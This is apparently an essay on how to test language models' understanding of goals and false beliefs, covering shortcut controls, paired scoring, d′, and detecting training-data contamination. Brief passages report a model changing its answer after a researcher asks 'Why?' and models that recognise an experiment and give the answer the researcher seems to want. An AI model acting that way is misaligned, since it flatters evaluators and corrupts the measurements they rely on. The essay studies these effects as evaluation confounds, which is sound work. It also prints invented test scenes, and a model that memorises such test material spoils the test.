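Much of the method comes from false-belief tests, in which a character does not know something the reader knows. In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, did about as well on such stories as nine-year-olds. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. GPT-3.5 gave a 99 per cent probability to the right answer, that Sam believes the bag is full of chocolate.

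Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to a story in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Each change should have made it unlikely that Sam would believe the bag contained chocolate. GPT-3.5 still assigned that belief a probability of 95 per cent when the bag was transparent, 98 per cent when Sam could not read, and 87 per cent when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself. In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. GPT-3.5 assigned a 99 per cent probability to Mark thinking the cat was in the basket, even though he had moved it himself.

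GPT-3.5 was also sensitive to an irrelevant formatting change. For the transparent bag, it correctly favoured popcorn as the food Sam loves eating, but an accidental double space in the prompt tipped it towards chocolate.

Ullman argued that a few failures like these should outweigh a high average. If a machine answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 correctly but fails on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised the answers and not learned to multiply. The argument is convincing as long as the failed question needs only the ability being tested. A person who can multiply might also get 213 × 261 wrong without a pencil, so evaluators need to know how people do on the altered items.

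Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, turned Ullman's changes into a set of 183 questions. They also added stories in which the label was accurate, because Kosinski's set had only false beliefs. GPT-4 got 97.5 per cent right on the original stories about moved objects. It got none right when the returning character could see the object, either because the containers were transparent or because the object sat on them instead of in them.

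An older model, text-davinci-002, scored 67 and 71 per cent on these two kinds of altered story. It may have done so without understanding them better, because a model that always names the object's real location will be right whenever the character can see the object, and wrong in the original stories.

Newer models have overcome most of these problems. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026), GPT-5, DeepSeek's R1 and a version of Claude got full marks on most of a new set of stories based on Ullman's changes. But nearly every model scored zero on the stories about moved objects in which the containers were transparent or the object sat on top of them. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is away. In its reasoning, Claude classified this as a "classic false belief task" and concluded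 that Adu would look on the chest.

### Five lean rivals in a goal story

Tests of goals have different shortcuts, so they need different alterations. The most likely shortcuts in a written story are listed below, each with a control in which the shortcut and goal inference give different answers.

| Lean rival | How it can produce the right answer | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The usual goal for the objects named | A kettle suggests a hot drink | Leave out the attempt, or write an attempt that points to an unusual goal |
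| Goal words in the story | "Struggling to reach" names the goal | Describe only movements and positions |
| Matching the outcome | The answer resembles what happened | Keep the outcome the same but change whether the agent meant it |
| A bias towards helpful answers | Someone who has dropped something gets an offer of help | Include an agent who needs no help |
| Cues in the answer options | The right option is longer or shares more words with the story | Show the options without the story, and use the same options in every version |

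*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) gives a false-belief example of the first rival. Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually there.

Besides leaving out the attempt, an evaluator can measure such associations directly. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* discusses a study that used GPT-3 to measure how predictable the answers to a false-belief task were from the text. If changing what the character knew still affected people's answers after accounting for this predictability, word patterns alone could not explain those answers. A small language model could provide a similar baseline for testing a large one.

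Words that reveal a character's goal are easy to miss. Hu and colleagues point to a story in Shapira's set that introduces a misleading label with "Yet, confusingly". The phrase leads the reader to expect a confused character, but the character's boss then tells her what is really there. In a goal story, "unfortunately", "finally" and even "but" can similarly reveal what a character wants. A reader of "She stretched towards the shelf but touched only air" already knows that she wanted something on the shelf.

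Shapira and colleagues suspected that training models to be helpful makes them treat every detail of a story as important, including a label the character cannot read. A follow-up question can trigger a related bias. In one of de Haan's stories, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it himself and then reads the label, "nike shoes". With its reasoning switched off, Claude answered that Jake believed the box held shoes. When the researchers asked "Why?", Claude replied that they were right to question this and changed its answer to toys. The researchers gave Claude partial credit, but their question may have hinted that the first answer was wrong.

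Cues in the answer options are a problem for multiple-choice tests in general. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) reports that simple features can predict benchmark answers. A model that beats chance when it sees only the options must be using something other than the agent's behaviour.

### One scene in six versions

The following scene is new and shows how these controls fit together. Every version starts in the same way: "Marta has a desk on the third floor. Olga inspects fire doors. They reach a heavy door at the end of a corridor." One of the women has a thick book under her arm. The versions continue as follows:

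1. **Attempt with goal words.** Marta tries to prop the door open with the book, but it keeps swinging shut.
2. **Plain attempt.** Marta pushes the door open, sets the book on the floor against its edge and lets go. The door swings shut and pushes the book along the floor. Marta opens the door, sets the book down closer to the hinge and lets go. The door swings shut.
3. **Baseline.** Marta stops in front of the door.
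4. **Accident.** Marta pushes the door open. The book slips from under her arm and lands on the floor against the edge of the door. The door swings shut and pushes the book along the floor.
5. **Same movements, unusual goal.** This is the plain attempt, except that Olga has the book and does everything Marta did.
6. **Irrelevant changes.** This is the plain attempt, except that Marta's desk is on the fifth floor, the book is green and the story introduces Olga first.

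The question is what the woman with the book would most like to see. The options are always the door staying open, the door shutting by itself, the book back under her arm, and a quiet place to read. The table shows which option each explanation predicts. A dash means that the rival explanation predicts none of the options, so the model would have to use another strategy.

| Version | Goal inference | Usual goal | Goal words | Matching the outcome | Helpful bias |
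|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt with goal words | Open | Read | Open | Shut | Open |
| Plain attempt | Open | Read | – | Shut | Open |
| Baseline | No firm answer | Read | – | – | – |
| Accident | Book back | Read | – | Shut | Open or book back |
| Same movements by Olga | Shut | Read | – | Shut | Open |
| Irrelevant changes | Open | Read | – | Shut | Open |

The helpful model treats whatever has just happened as a problem to fix. A model that relies only on the options would choose the same one in every version. The plain attempt, the accident and Olga's version matter most, because none of the rivals predicts the right answer in all three. A model that gets only the first version right may have needed the word "prop".

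The accident also tests a rival explanation that Huang and colleagues raised about Meltzoff's objects. A book lying against an open door looks like a doorstop, so a model that responds only to how the objects fit together will say that Marta wants the door to stay open even when she has dropped the book by accident.

Marta's plain attempt and Olga's version differ only in the name of the woman with the book, so a model cannot tell them apart by which objects or jobs the story mentions. In the terms of the coffee example, Olga's job changes the prior, while the movements provide the same evidence. Marta presumably wants the door to stay open, but Olga, a fire-door inspector, is probably checking that it still closes.

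However, a model could answer "shut" in Olga's version without paying attention to the book, because fire-door inspectors generally like doors to shut. The evaluator should run a second baseline in which Olga just stops in front of the door. If models answer "shut" equally often there, her version shows that they use the context but not that they use the action. The evaluator could also write a version in which Olga finished her inspection yesterday and has come back for a ladder on the other side of the door. The same movements would then suggest that she wants the door to stay open.

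The irrelevant changes also need to be chosen carefully, since replacing the book with a brick would be relevant: people often use bricks as doorstops. Irrelevant changes matter because a model could learn to switch its answer whenever the versions differ. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) controls for a similar confusion in false-belief stories. Some pairs of stories differ in whether the character's belief is out of date but have the same right answer, and others differ in the right answer but not in whether the belief is out of date.

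### Changing one thing at a time

Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, take five principles for testing language models from research on animals:

- Design controls with an adversarial attitude, looking for other ways to explain a success.
- Check that the result holds when the materials change.
- Study how the subject fails, instead of only counting failures.
- Keep claims about behaviour separate from claims about the mechanism behind it.
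- Adapt the test to the subject, while noting the subject's limits.

Animal researchers learned from experience to check for shortcuts. *Position* describes chimpanzees that chose the picture matching a sample more than 90 per cent of the time. Further controls showed that they had learned 17 separate responses rather than a general idea of matching. In another experiment, researchers testing whether macaques could tell numbers of dots apart kept the total dark area constant so that the monkeys couldn't rely on it. But then pictures with more dots had smaller dots, which gave the monkeys another cue. The researchers ended up using seven sets of pictures, each meant to rule out a different shortcut.

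Rane and colleagues applied the principles to transitive inference, such as concluding that A is bigger than C because A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C. They gave GPT-4o the order of several items, one neighbouring pair at a time, and asked it to compare two of the items. In the last version, the model had to learn the order by trial and error.

| Materials | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three items, A compared with C | 100% |
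| Animals in their true order of size | 97% |
| Random strings of characters | 92% |
| Animals in reverse order of size | 78% |
| Words whose order the model learned from feedback | 40% |

A model can answer from what it knows about animals when they are in their true order. It can't do this with random strings, and the small drop in accuracy suggests that GPT-4o mostly did not need that knowledge. Accuracy fell much further when the animals were reversed, so that the premises contradicted what the model knew. An unusual goal in a story likewise contradicts what the model knows about goals, so it is a stricter control than unfamiliar objects.

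The last version is harder to interpret. GPT-4o saw two words at a time, chose one and learned whether it was right. It mastered the neighbouring pairs within three to five trials each, but did no better than guessing on new pairs. Rane and colleagues concluded that it had no general ability to make transitive inferences. However, this version removed the words that express an order and required the model to learn from feedback, so either change could explain the failure. Feedback on separate pairs also does not by itself imply an order. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock does not beat paper.

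Changing one detail at a time avoids this problem. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, used this approach to find out why models failed when a mislabelled container was transparent. They added one piece of information at a time to the story:

| What the story said | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 20% |
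| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Explaining what "transparent" means made no difference, so GPT-4's problem was probably not with the word. A sentence of nearly the same length about recognising the label helped much less than the addition in the last row, so the large improvement there is not just the result of a longer story. GPT-4 seems not to have inferred that someone who looks at something knows what it is.

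Pi and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was doing more than matching patterns but lacked a robust understanding of other minds. The last row only modestly supports the first part of that conclusion, because a story that says she recognises the contents nearly states what she believes. Similarly, a goal story that says Marta "wants somewhere to wedge the book" would help a model that had not understood the purpose of her movements, but it would no longer test whether the model can infer her goal.

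### When the alteration is at fault

A change to a story can make the answer key wrong or add an auxiliary demand, and in either case a low score is weak evidence about the model. The answer key may be wrong for the story of Adu's flower. It is correct only if he sees the flower on the suitcase as soon as he comes in. Some readers may imagine him going straight to the chest out of habit, so answering "on the chest" may not be a clear error.

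Auxiliary demands affect people too. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, which Hu and colleagues cite, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) found that people did worse on altered false-belief stories, although models did worse still. The altered stories required readers to combine what a character believed with how transparent materials work. Someone who doesn't know what "transparent" means could fail for that reason alone.

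Researchers can deal with much of this by giving the same versions to people. If nearly everyone agrees on Olga's goal and a model gives a different answer, the model is probably wrong. If people split between "shut" and "open", researchers can drop the item or compare the model's answers with the split. If a version is harder for both people and the model, they can compare how far each score falls. Suppose people's scores fall from 95 to 85 per cent when the goal words are removed, while a model's score falls from 95 to 40. The added difficulty for people can then explain only a small part of the model's drop.

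The human answers have to be collected from people, not predicted by a model. An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a story in which Alice puts her violin in one of four containers and her sister moves it while Alice is out. Between 59 and 71 per cent of people's answers favoured the original container, depending on the condition. GPT-5 predicted 80 to 85 per cent. About half of its reasoning traces referred to published findings, which mostly come from simpler stories with two containers.

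A version of a task may be difficult for models in ways that human data cannot reveal. A factual question about each scene helps detect this difficulty. If a model cannot say whether Marta's door ended up open or shut, its answer about what she wanted provides little evidence of whether it can infer goals.

### Scoring both halves of a pair

Scoring matters as much as the choice of versions. Consider some invented data from a helping task like the one LaMDA took. A model reads 100 pairs of stories, in which someone drops an object by accident in one version and on purpose in the other. It should offer help only after the accident. It offers help after 95 of the accidental drops and 80 of the deliberate ones. The table compares it with two models that understand nothing:

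| Scoring method | This model | Always offers help | Flips a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents only | 95% | 100% | 50% |
| Both versions | 57.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Pairs with both answers right | 15–20% | 0% | 25% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

The tested model gets a high score on the accident version alone, with 95 right out of 100, but a model that always offers help would get all 100 right. Over both versions, the tested model is right 115 times out of 200, or 57.5 per cent. It can get at most 20 pairs fully right, because it is right about only 20 deliberate drops.

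Shapira and colleagues recommend requiring both answers in a pair to be right. This gives no credit to a model that always offers help, but it can hide a real ability. The invented model scores lower on this measure than random guessing would, even though its answers depend on whether the drop was an accident. It helped only after the accident in 15 to 20 pairs, and only after the deliberate drop in at most five. Even a split of 20 to 5 would happen by chance only about once in 250 tries.

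Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", separates a model's ability to tell the versions apart from its general tendency to help. It compares how often the model helps when it should with how often it helps when it should not:

d′ = z(0.95) − z(0.80) = 1.64 − 0.84 = 0.80

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so a proportion of one half becomes 0. A d′ of 0 means that the model offers help equally often in both versions. Someone who helped after 90 per cent of accidents and 10 per cent of deliberate drops would have a d′ of about 2.6. A model with a d′ of 0.80 and no bias towards helping would offer help after about 66 per cent of accidents and 34 per cent of deliberate drops. The invented model is therefore somewhat sensitive to the difference but strongly biased towards offering help. The formula has no finite value when a proportion is exactly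 0 or 1, so researchers usually add 0.5 to each count before calculating the proportions.

All these figures assume 100 different scenes. If the evaluator had written five scenes and run each pair 20 times, the 20 fully correct pairs could all come from a single scene. Repeated samples show how consistently a model answers one scene, but they say little about how it would handle a new one. A standard formula from survey research estimates how many independent answers a set of repeated ones is worth:

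effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of answers, m is the number of samples per scene, and ρ measures how strongly answers to the same scene resemble each other, from 0 to 1. With five scenes, 20 samples each and a ρ of 0.5, the 100 answers carry about as much information as 10 independent ones. Drawing more samples from the same five scenes would not raise this above 10.

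Pi and colleagues sampled each version of their 14 scenarios 20 times. In their statistical analysis, they allowed for some scenarios being harder than others but assumed that an added sentence had the same effect in every scenario, which can make a result look more certain than it is. Counting the scenarios in which performance improved avoids that assumption. They reported that stating what the character recognised improved GPT-4's performance in 13 of the 14, which would happen by chance only about once in a thousand tries if the statement had no effect.

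For the same total number of samples, it is usually better to use more scenes than to sample each scene more often. If answers to the same scene have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, two samples from each of 50 scenes are equivalent to about 67 independent answers, while 20 samples from each of five scenes are equivalent to about 10.

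## Finding and handling contamination

Adding more scenes makes a score more precise, but this helps little if the model's training data included those scenes or the experiment behind them. An evaluator needs to know what kinds of related text the model was trained on, because some kinds give away the answer, while others give the model no more of an advantage than children get from growing up among people.

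### What a model may have read

Training data can overlap with a test in four ways, shown here for Meltzoff's failed attempts.

| In the training data | Example | What the model could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact item | The wording of the test question, with its answer | Repeat the answer |
| A paraphrase | The same scene with a metal rod in place of the dumbbell | Match the scene and repeat the answer |
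| The design and its expected result | A textbook's statement that toddlers complete the act the adult failed to complete | Apply the finding to a scene nobody has written before |
| Ordinary stories of the same form | A novel in which a woman tugs at a stuck drawer | Learn what people who tug at drawers usually want |

A model that remembers the item or a paraphrase of it can answer without working out anything about the agent, so exposure to either undermines a claim of goal understanding. Ying and colleagues point out that children meet false beliefs naturally as they grow up, whereas a model may have seen the test items along with the expected answers. Reading a novel about a stuck drawer is much closer to the child's experience. Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, calls exposure to somewhat similar tasks "inevitable and central to our argument",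 because he thinks an ability to track mental states may develop from such stories, as it seems to in children. The same reasoning applies to goals. Exposure to ordinary stories is a problem only when their usual ending happens to be the right answer, and a control with an unusual goal can detect this.

Knowledge of the design is the hardest case to judge. In a false-belief story, it practically gives away the answer, which is the place where the character left the object. It gives away less in a failed-attempt task. A model that has learned that toddlers do what the adult was trying to do must still infer what this adult was trying to do. But it has also learned that the adult had a goal other than the visible outcome, which may be enough to eliminate three of four options. Knowledge of the design is therefore a bigger threat to multiple-choice items than to open questions.

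### New names, new stories and generated stories

After LaMDA cited the source papers in a pilot, Kosoy and colleagues disguised their experiments. The Sally-Anne task, a well-known false-belief test, became the Rose-Eliza task, and they changed objects and colours. They also replaced invented words, changing "Blicket" to "Zerpda". Alison Gopnik had used "Blicket" in experiments on cause and effect because no child would have heard it, but the word is now common in the developmental literature.

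These changes break an exact match and may stop a model from reciting a citation. But the design is still easy to recognise, because a story in which Rose leaves the room and Eliza moves her toy is still the Sally-Anne task. LaMDA confidently identified a Zerpda as a bright blue wig, so it is very unlikely that it was reciting the answer there. Running the items under both the old and the new names would show how much the old names helped the model.

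Kosoy and colleagues also thought it was an advantage that LaMDA had not been trained on people's ratings. They suspected that such training might remove the mistakes that a developmental test looks for. A model trained on ratings could then stop making those mistakes even if the experiment was not in its training data.

Kosinski had a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis write new stories in August 2021. The models he tested were trained on data collected before September 2021, which is very unlikely to have included the original stories, though Kosinski revised them in 2023. The training data could still have included the task design, which is decades old. He argued that a model would need something like theory of mind to adapt a memorised solution to his control stories, in which the character's belief is true.

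Kosinski's results suggest that the controls lowered scores more than the new wording did. GPT-3-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, solved 90 per cent of the tasks in their first version and 60 per cent after he removed some confounds. It solved only 20 per cent once each task included the control stories. Part of that last drop comes from stricter scoring, because a single error in sixteen answers now failed the whole task. But GPT-4 was scored by the same rule and fell only from 95 to 75 per cent over all the changes. With new stories alone, the older model would have looked almost as good as GPT-4.

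The protection also lasts only until models are trained on the stories. Kosinski put them online, and critics have published altered versions, so the data for a model trained in 2026 may include both.

Strachan and colleagues compared performance on published items with performance on new ones they wrote, which had the same logic but different content. Their hinting test comes closest to measuring goal understanding, since the reader must work out what a speaker wants someone to do. It had ten published items and six new ones. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference between the sets, while LLaMA2-70B and human participants did better on the new items. The human result suggests that the new items were easier. A model that had memorised some of the published hints could therefore show no gap, because the easier new items would offset the benefit of memorisation.

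The order of the items may also have distorted the comparison, because every session presented the published items before the new ones in the same chat. In a separate test of irony, GPT-3.5 made more errors early in a session than late. If practice helped on the other tests too, it would have favoured the new items and hidden some of the benefit of having seen the published ones. Mixing the two sets in random order would avoid this. Strachan and colleagues acknowledge that new items are a convincing control for tests with open answers, such as hints, but a weak one for false-belief stories, whose regular structure allows shortcuts.

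*CogToM* carries another risk, because GPT-5.1 expanded five to ten sets of questions for each task into 75 to 150 and was then tested on them. A model tends to write stories that are predictable to it, which may make the questions easier for it than for other models. During human checking, the researchers revised or discarded questions on which the annotators' answer differed from GPT-5.1's.

This removes wrong answer keys and confused stories, but it does not make the design less familiar or add situations beyond those GPT-5.1 came up with. It can also raise GPT-5.1's score, because annotators are most likely to discard the questions it got wrong. If it agreed with the annotators on 80 of 100 draft questions and they discarded half of the other 20, its score would rise from 80 to 89 per cent (80 out of 90) with no change in its ability. It would be safer to discard a question only when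 people disagree with one another, without looking at the answer of any model in the test.

The researchers wrote the questions in Chinese and translated them into English by machine, with manual checks. Comparing the two versions partially tests whether GPT-5.1 benefits from its own wording. If it does, its lead over other models should be larger in Chinese than in English. An advantage from predictable plots would remain after translation.

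### Looking for traces of the test

Evaluators can also look for signs that a particular model has met a particular test. The methods need very different kinds of access.

| Method | What the evaluator needs | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | The training data | Exact items, and paraphrases with extra work |
| Completing an item | The model's continuation of raw text | Exact items |
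| Item order | The probabilities the model gives to text, and usually hundreds of items | A test set copied in its published order |
| Published against new items | The model's answers, and new items of equal difficulty | An advantage on items the model has seen |

A text-overlap search cuts each test item into short runs of consecutive words, stores the runs in an index and looks for them in every training document. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the developers of a family of open models used runs of eight words, gave rare runs more weight and required closer matches for short items. Test items had entered the training data through web pages that quote them, artificial training problems based on them, and public datasets that include test questions. The developers scanned for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which they reported results. This kind of search would not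 protect a test adapted from a psychology journal unless someone had put it on the list of benchmarks.

Such searches can fail through ordinary mistakes. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes another open model, reports that the first version of its filter missed one benchmark because of a processing fault and handled another incorrectly. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found at least 49.5 per cent of a logic-puzzle benchmark word for word in data used for Olmo 3's later training. Olmo 3's developers have since fixed the error.

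Paraphrases are a more serious problem for overlap searches. "The stick came down beside the button" and "the rod landed next to the switch" share no three-word sequence. Spiesberger and colleagues collected training examples that posed the same programming task as a test item in different words, then ran several developers' published filters on them. No single filter removed more than 6.5 per cent of the examples.

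To find paraphrases, the researchers converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, retrieved the training texts closest to each test item, and used a language model to judge which of them posed the same task. They found at least one paraphrase for 76 per cent of the problems in one benchmark and for all of them in another, though they searched only 1 per cent of the data from the first stage of training. Paraphrases were still rare in the data as a whole, so most of a test can be contaminated even if a developer reports that contamination affects only a tiny fraction of documents.

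When the training data is secret, an evaluator can give the model the beginning of an item and see whether it produces the rest. The usual procedure supplies the first 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the words as plain text, lets the model continue with its most probable words, and compares the output with the original ending. But a model can also complete a predictable sentence without having seen it before. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) measured how often this happens by running the procedure on seven open models, using items that included 30 problems from a mathematics contest held after all seven models were released.

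Models that could not have seen the problems still reproduced the ending exactly in 6.2 per cent of cases when given 80 per cent of the text, but never when given 60 per cent or less. Contest problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that is left after 80 per cent of the text. A story about goals that ends with "What was he trying to do?" would cause the same false alarms. Anand recommends giving at most 60 per cent of an item, leaving at least 15 words to complete, and testing models from other developers on the same items. If they all produce the ending, it is probably just predictable.

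A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one. Earlier researchers had found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from Alibaba, could exactly complete 54.6 per cent of the problems in a well-known benchmark. Anand tested a model that DeepSeek had built by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B further, and found almost no recall beyond what other models also showed. The further training may have removed the model's ability to recite the problems without removing whatever it gained from them, but the experiment cannot establish this.

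The item-order test uses a clue that has nothing to do with the answers. If a test set lists its questions in an arbitrary order, a model that has never seen the set has no reason to find that order more probable than any other. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, divide the set into blocks and calculate a difference for each:

s = log P(published order) − average log P(shuffled orders)

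Here P is the probability the model assigns to the text of the whole block. Without contamination, s should average zero across the blocks. An average clearly above zero is evidence that the model learned the published order, and an ordinary significance test controls how often chance alone would lead to that conclusion.

To check the method, the researchers trained a small model on text containing ten test sets, each inserted between one and a hundred times. The method detected all seven sets that appeared ten or more times and none of the three that appeared once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies.

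Few developmental tests suit this method. Meltzoff used five objects and Kosinski wrote 40 tasks, while the sets used to test the method had at least 500 items. Psychologists also tend to group items by type or order them by difficulty, so a model that has never seen the items may still prefer the published order because it makes sense. Many companies do not provide the probabilities the method requires. The method also detects only verbatim copies, so it could miss a model that has read a hundred summaries of the original study.

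### Comparing published items with new ones

Comparing scores on published and new items requires no special access, but the two sets must be equally hard. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, took unusual care over this. They had people write 1,205 problems to match a public set, with similar numbers of steps and similarly large answers. They then made three checks:

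- People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 20.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones.
- Two models released before the public set scored about the same on both.

Some models scored up to 8 per cent lower on the new problems, and several model families showed a drop at almost every size. The leading models showed little or none.

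A psychologist cannot easily repeat the check with older models, because a model old enough to have no trace of a 1995 experiment in its training data would be too weak to attempt the task. Psychologists can still test people, however. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* gave newly rewritten versions of standard tests to both models and children aged seven to ten, which provides a baseline from real children for the new items.

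Suppose a model gets 92 per cent of published items right and 74 per cent of new ones. If the sets are equally hard and the model always answers memorised items correctly, the share it has memorised, m, follows from the two scores:

0.92 = m + (1 − m) × 0.74

m = (0.92 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

The model has apparently memorised about 69 per cent of the published items. It would have got 74 per cent of those right without having memorised them, so memory added 18 percentage points to its score.

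The estimate of m is sensitive to the assumptions. If the published items are slightly easier, so that the model would have scored 80 per cent on them without having memorised any, m falls to 60 per cent. If the model answers memorised items correctly only 95 per cent of the time, m rises to 86 per cent. With 50 items in each set, the 18-point gap has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 32 points, so the 69 per cent estimate is also very rough.

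A gap of zero is weaker evidence against memorisation than it looks, partly because the expected gap is m, the share of published items memorised, multiplied by the share of new items the model gets wrong. A model that gets 98 per cent of new items right would show a gap of only 2 points even if it had memorised every published one. Zhang and colleagues explain the leading models' results in a similar way, suggesting that the models may have seen the old problems but could solve new ones anyway.

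The other reason is that the new items have the same design as the old ones. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of a benchmark of story-based reasoning problems and tested it on both halves. The model scored 66 per cent before this training. Afterwards, it scored 87.9 per cent on the half used for training and 87.3 per cent on the other half. An evaluator who compared the halves would have found almost no gap and concluded that the score was uncontaminated, although the training had raised it by more than 20 points.

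The model may have learned to reason better in general, or only to handle this kind of puzzle. Its score on a related set of detective stories did not change, but it was close to chance both before and after, so the stories may have been too hard to reveal an improvement. Results varied on other benchmarks. On one set of programming problems, training on exact copies raised the score mainly on the half the model had seen, so comparing the halves would have detected the contamination.

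Even a few paraphrased test items in the training data can raise a model's scores. In a separate experiment, the researchers mixed paraphrases into ordinary training data at a rate they considered realistic, four for each item in 10,000 examples. Scores on unseen items from the same benchmark were 10 to 11 points higher than after training without the paraphrases. A model trained on old stories can therefore have an advantage on new ones that follow the same published design. To detect that advantage, an evaluator needs items for which the answer expected in the famous experiment is wrong.

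### When a familiar scene causes the mistake

Such items also carry the risk that a model that has the ability will repeat the famous answer, as Claude apparently did with Adu's flower.

Meltzoff's experiment could mislead a model in the same way. In his adult-manipulation condition, the adult pushes the ends of the dumbbell inwards. A model that recognises the dumbbell may still answer that he wants to pull it apart, because every account of the study gives that as the goal. An evaluator can check by also describing to the model a man who presses the end caps of a curtain rod inwards. If the model makes the mistake only with the dumbbell, its memory of the study is probably interfering. If it also answers that the man wants to pull off the caps, it is more likely to be failing to infer goals from actions.

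Without a version like the curtain rod, the cause of a failure can be unclear. When people and GPT models failed altered false-belief stories, Strachan and colleagues could not tell whether either group had followed a familiar script or overlooked the physics of transparent containers.

Contamination can thus distort a model's scores on both the famous version of a task and the altered one. Suppose a model infers goals correctly in 80 per cent of unfamiliar scenes. Memory might raise its score on the famous version to 95 per cent, and interference from that memory might lower its score on the altered version to 40 per cent. A reader could conclude from the 55-point drop that the model understands almost nothing, although its ability lies between the two scores. The interference still matters to anyone who plans to use the model, because real situations sometimes resemble famous stories.

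### Models that recognise the experiment

Models' responses now often show that they recognize the experiment. Claude called the story of Adu's flower a classic task, and GPT-5 often cited published findings when predicting people's answers about Alice's violin.

Recognizing a study can raise a model's score on the standard version of a task and lower it on an altered version. It can also lead the model to answer a different question. If a model that has identified the study is asked what the man was trying to do, it may report what toddlers did in 1995 or give the answer the researcher seems to want. Human volunteers who guess the purpose of an experiment cause the same problem, so psychologists often hide the purpose until the end.

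An evaluator can search the model's reasoning for signs of recognition, such as researchers' names or the phrase "classic task", and report scores separately for items with and without them. Finding no such signs proves little, since a model can recognise an experiment without mentioning it. A difference in scores suggests contamination but does not establish it, because the items a model recognises may also be the easiest. A more informative test is to write each scene in two forms, one close to the published experiment and one in an unfamiliar setting, and see whether the answer changes. The evaluator can also ask the model whether the scene resembles a known study, but should wait until it has answered, so that the question does not prompt the recognition.

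A model with web access can look up the questions and answers during the test, even if it has not memorized the experiment. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes this as "search-time contamination". Turning off web access prevents it. If the test requires the web, researchers can check the search log to see whether it happened.

### Naive subjects

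Animal researchers try to test naive subjects, which have no experience of the task. When that is impossible, they can record each animal's past experience and give special weight to its first trial. *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a reply to Kosinski, urges researchers to adopt the controls of animal and developmental research more fully, including controls for associative learning.

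Strachan and colleagues describe each new chat as a "new naive participant". The model is naive only in that it has no access to earlier chats, since the training data is the same in every chat. Fifteen sessions with GPT-4 are more like fifteen tests of one well-read subject whose memory is erased after each test than tests of fifteen different subjects.

When a model's training data is open, researchers can search it for accounts of the experiment. They could also remove every account they find and train a model on the rest, so that it has had almost no exposure to the experiment. If that model passed, the result would be unusually strong evidence of goal understanding. A failure would be hard to interpret, because the models researchers can afford to train this way are usually much weaker than the leading ones.

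For the leading models, unpublished items come closest to a first trial. Using them still carries some risk of a leak, because the evaluator has to send them to the company that runs the model. Zhang and colleagues thought companies were unlikely to train on such material, but they kept some finished problems out of their test in case it leaked. They also delayed publishing the full set until models had nearly mastered it or June 2025, whichever came first. Someone testing goal understanding could do the same and publish a few sample items at the start, so that readers can judge the design while most scenes stay unseen.

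## Checking a score against other evidence

Suppose a model has passed a careful test using scenes it had never encountered. It distinguished Marta's attempts to prop the door open from her accident with the book, and it answered correctly about Olga, the fire-door inspector. This is good evidence of how the model handles written scenes of this kind. The claim that it understands goals implies much more, and an evaluator can check some of those implications.

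### Do models that pass one goal test pass others?

If a failed-attempt test and a barrier test both measure goal understanding, models that do well on one should do well on the other. But large, well-trained models tend to beat small ones at almost everything, so two tests can agree across models without measuring anything to do with goals. A partial correlation corrects for this. It estimates how closely two scores would be related among models of equal general ability:

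partial correlation = (a − bc) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²))

The partial correlation between two goal tests, controlling for general ability, is (a − bc) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²)), where a is the correlation between the tests, and b and c are their correlations with general ability. If the tests correlate 0.70 with each other and 0.80 each with general ability, the partial correlation is (0.70 − 0.64) / 0.36, or about 0.17, so most of the apparent agreement is gone. If they correlated 0.85 with each other, the partial correlation would be about 0.58. The correction can also remove too much, because understanding goals may be part of what makes a model generally able.

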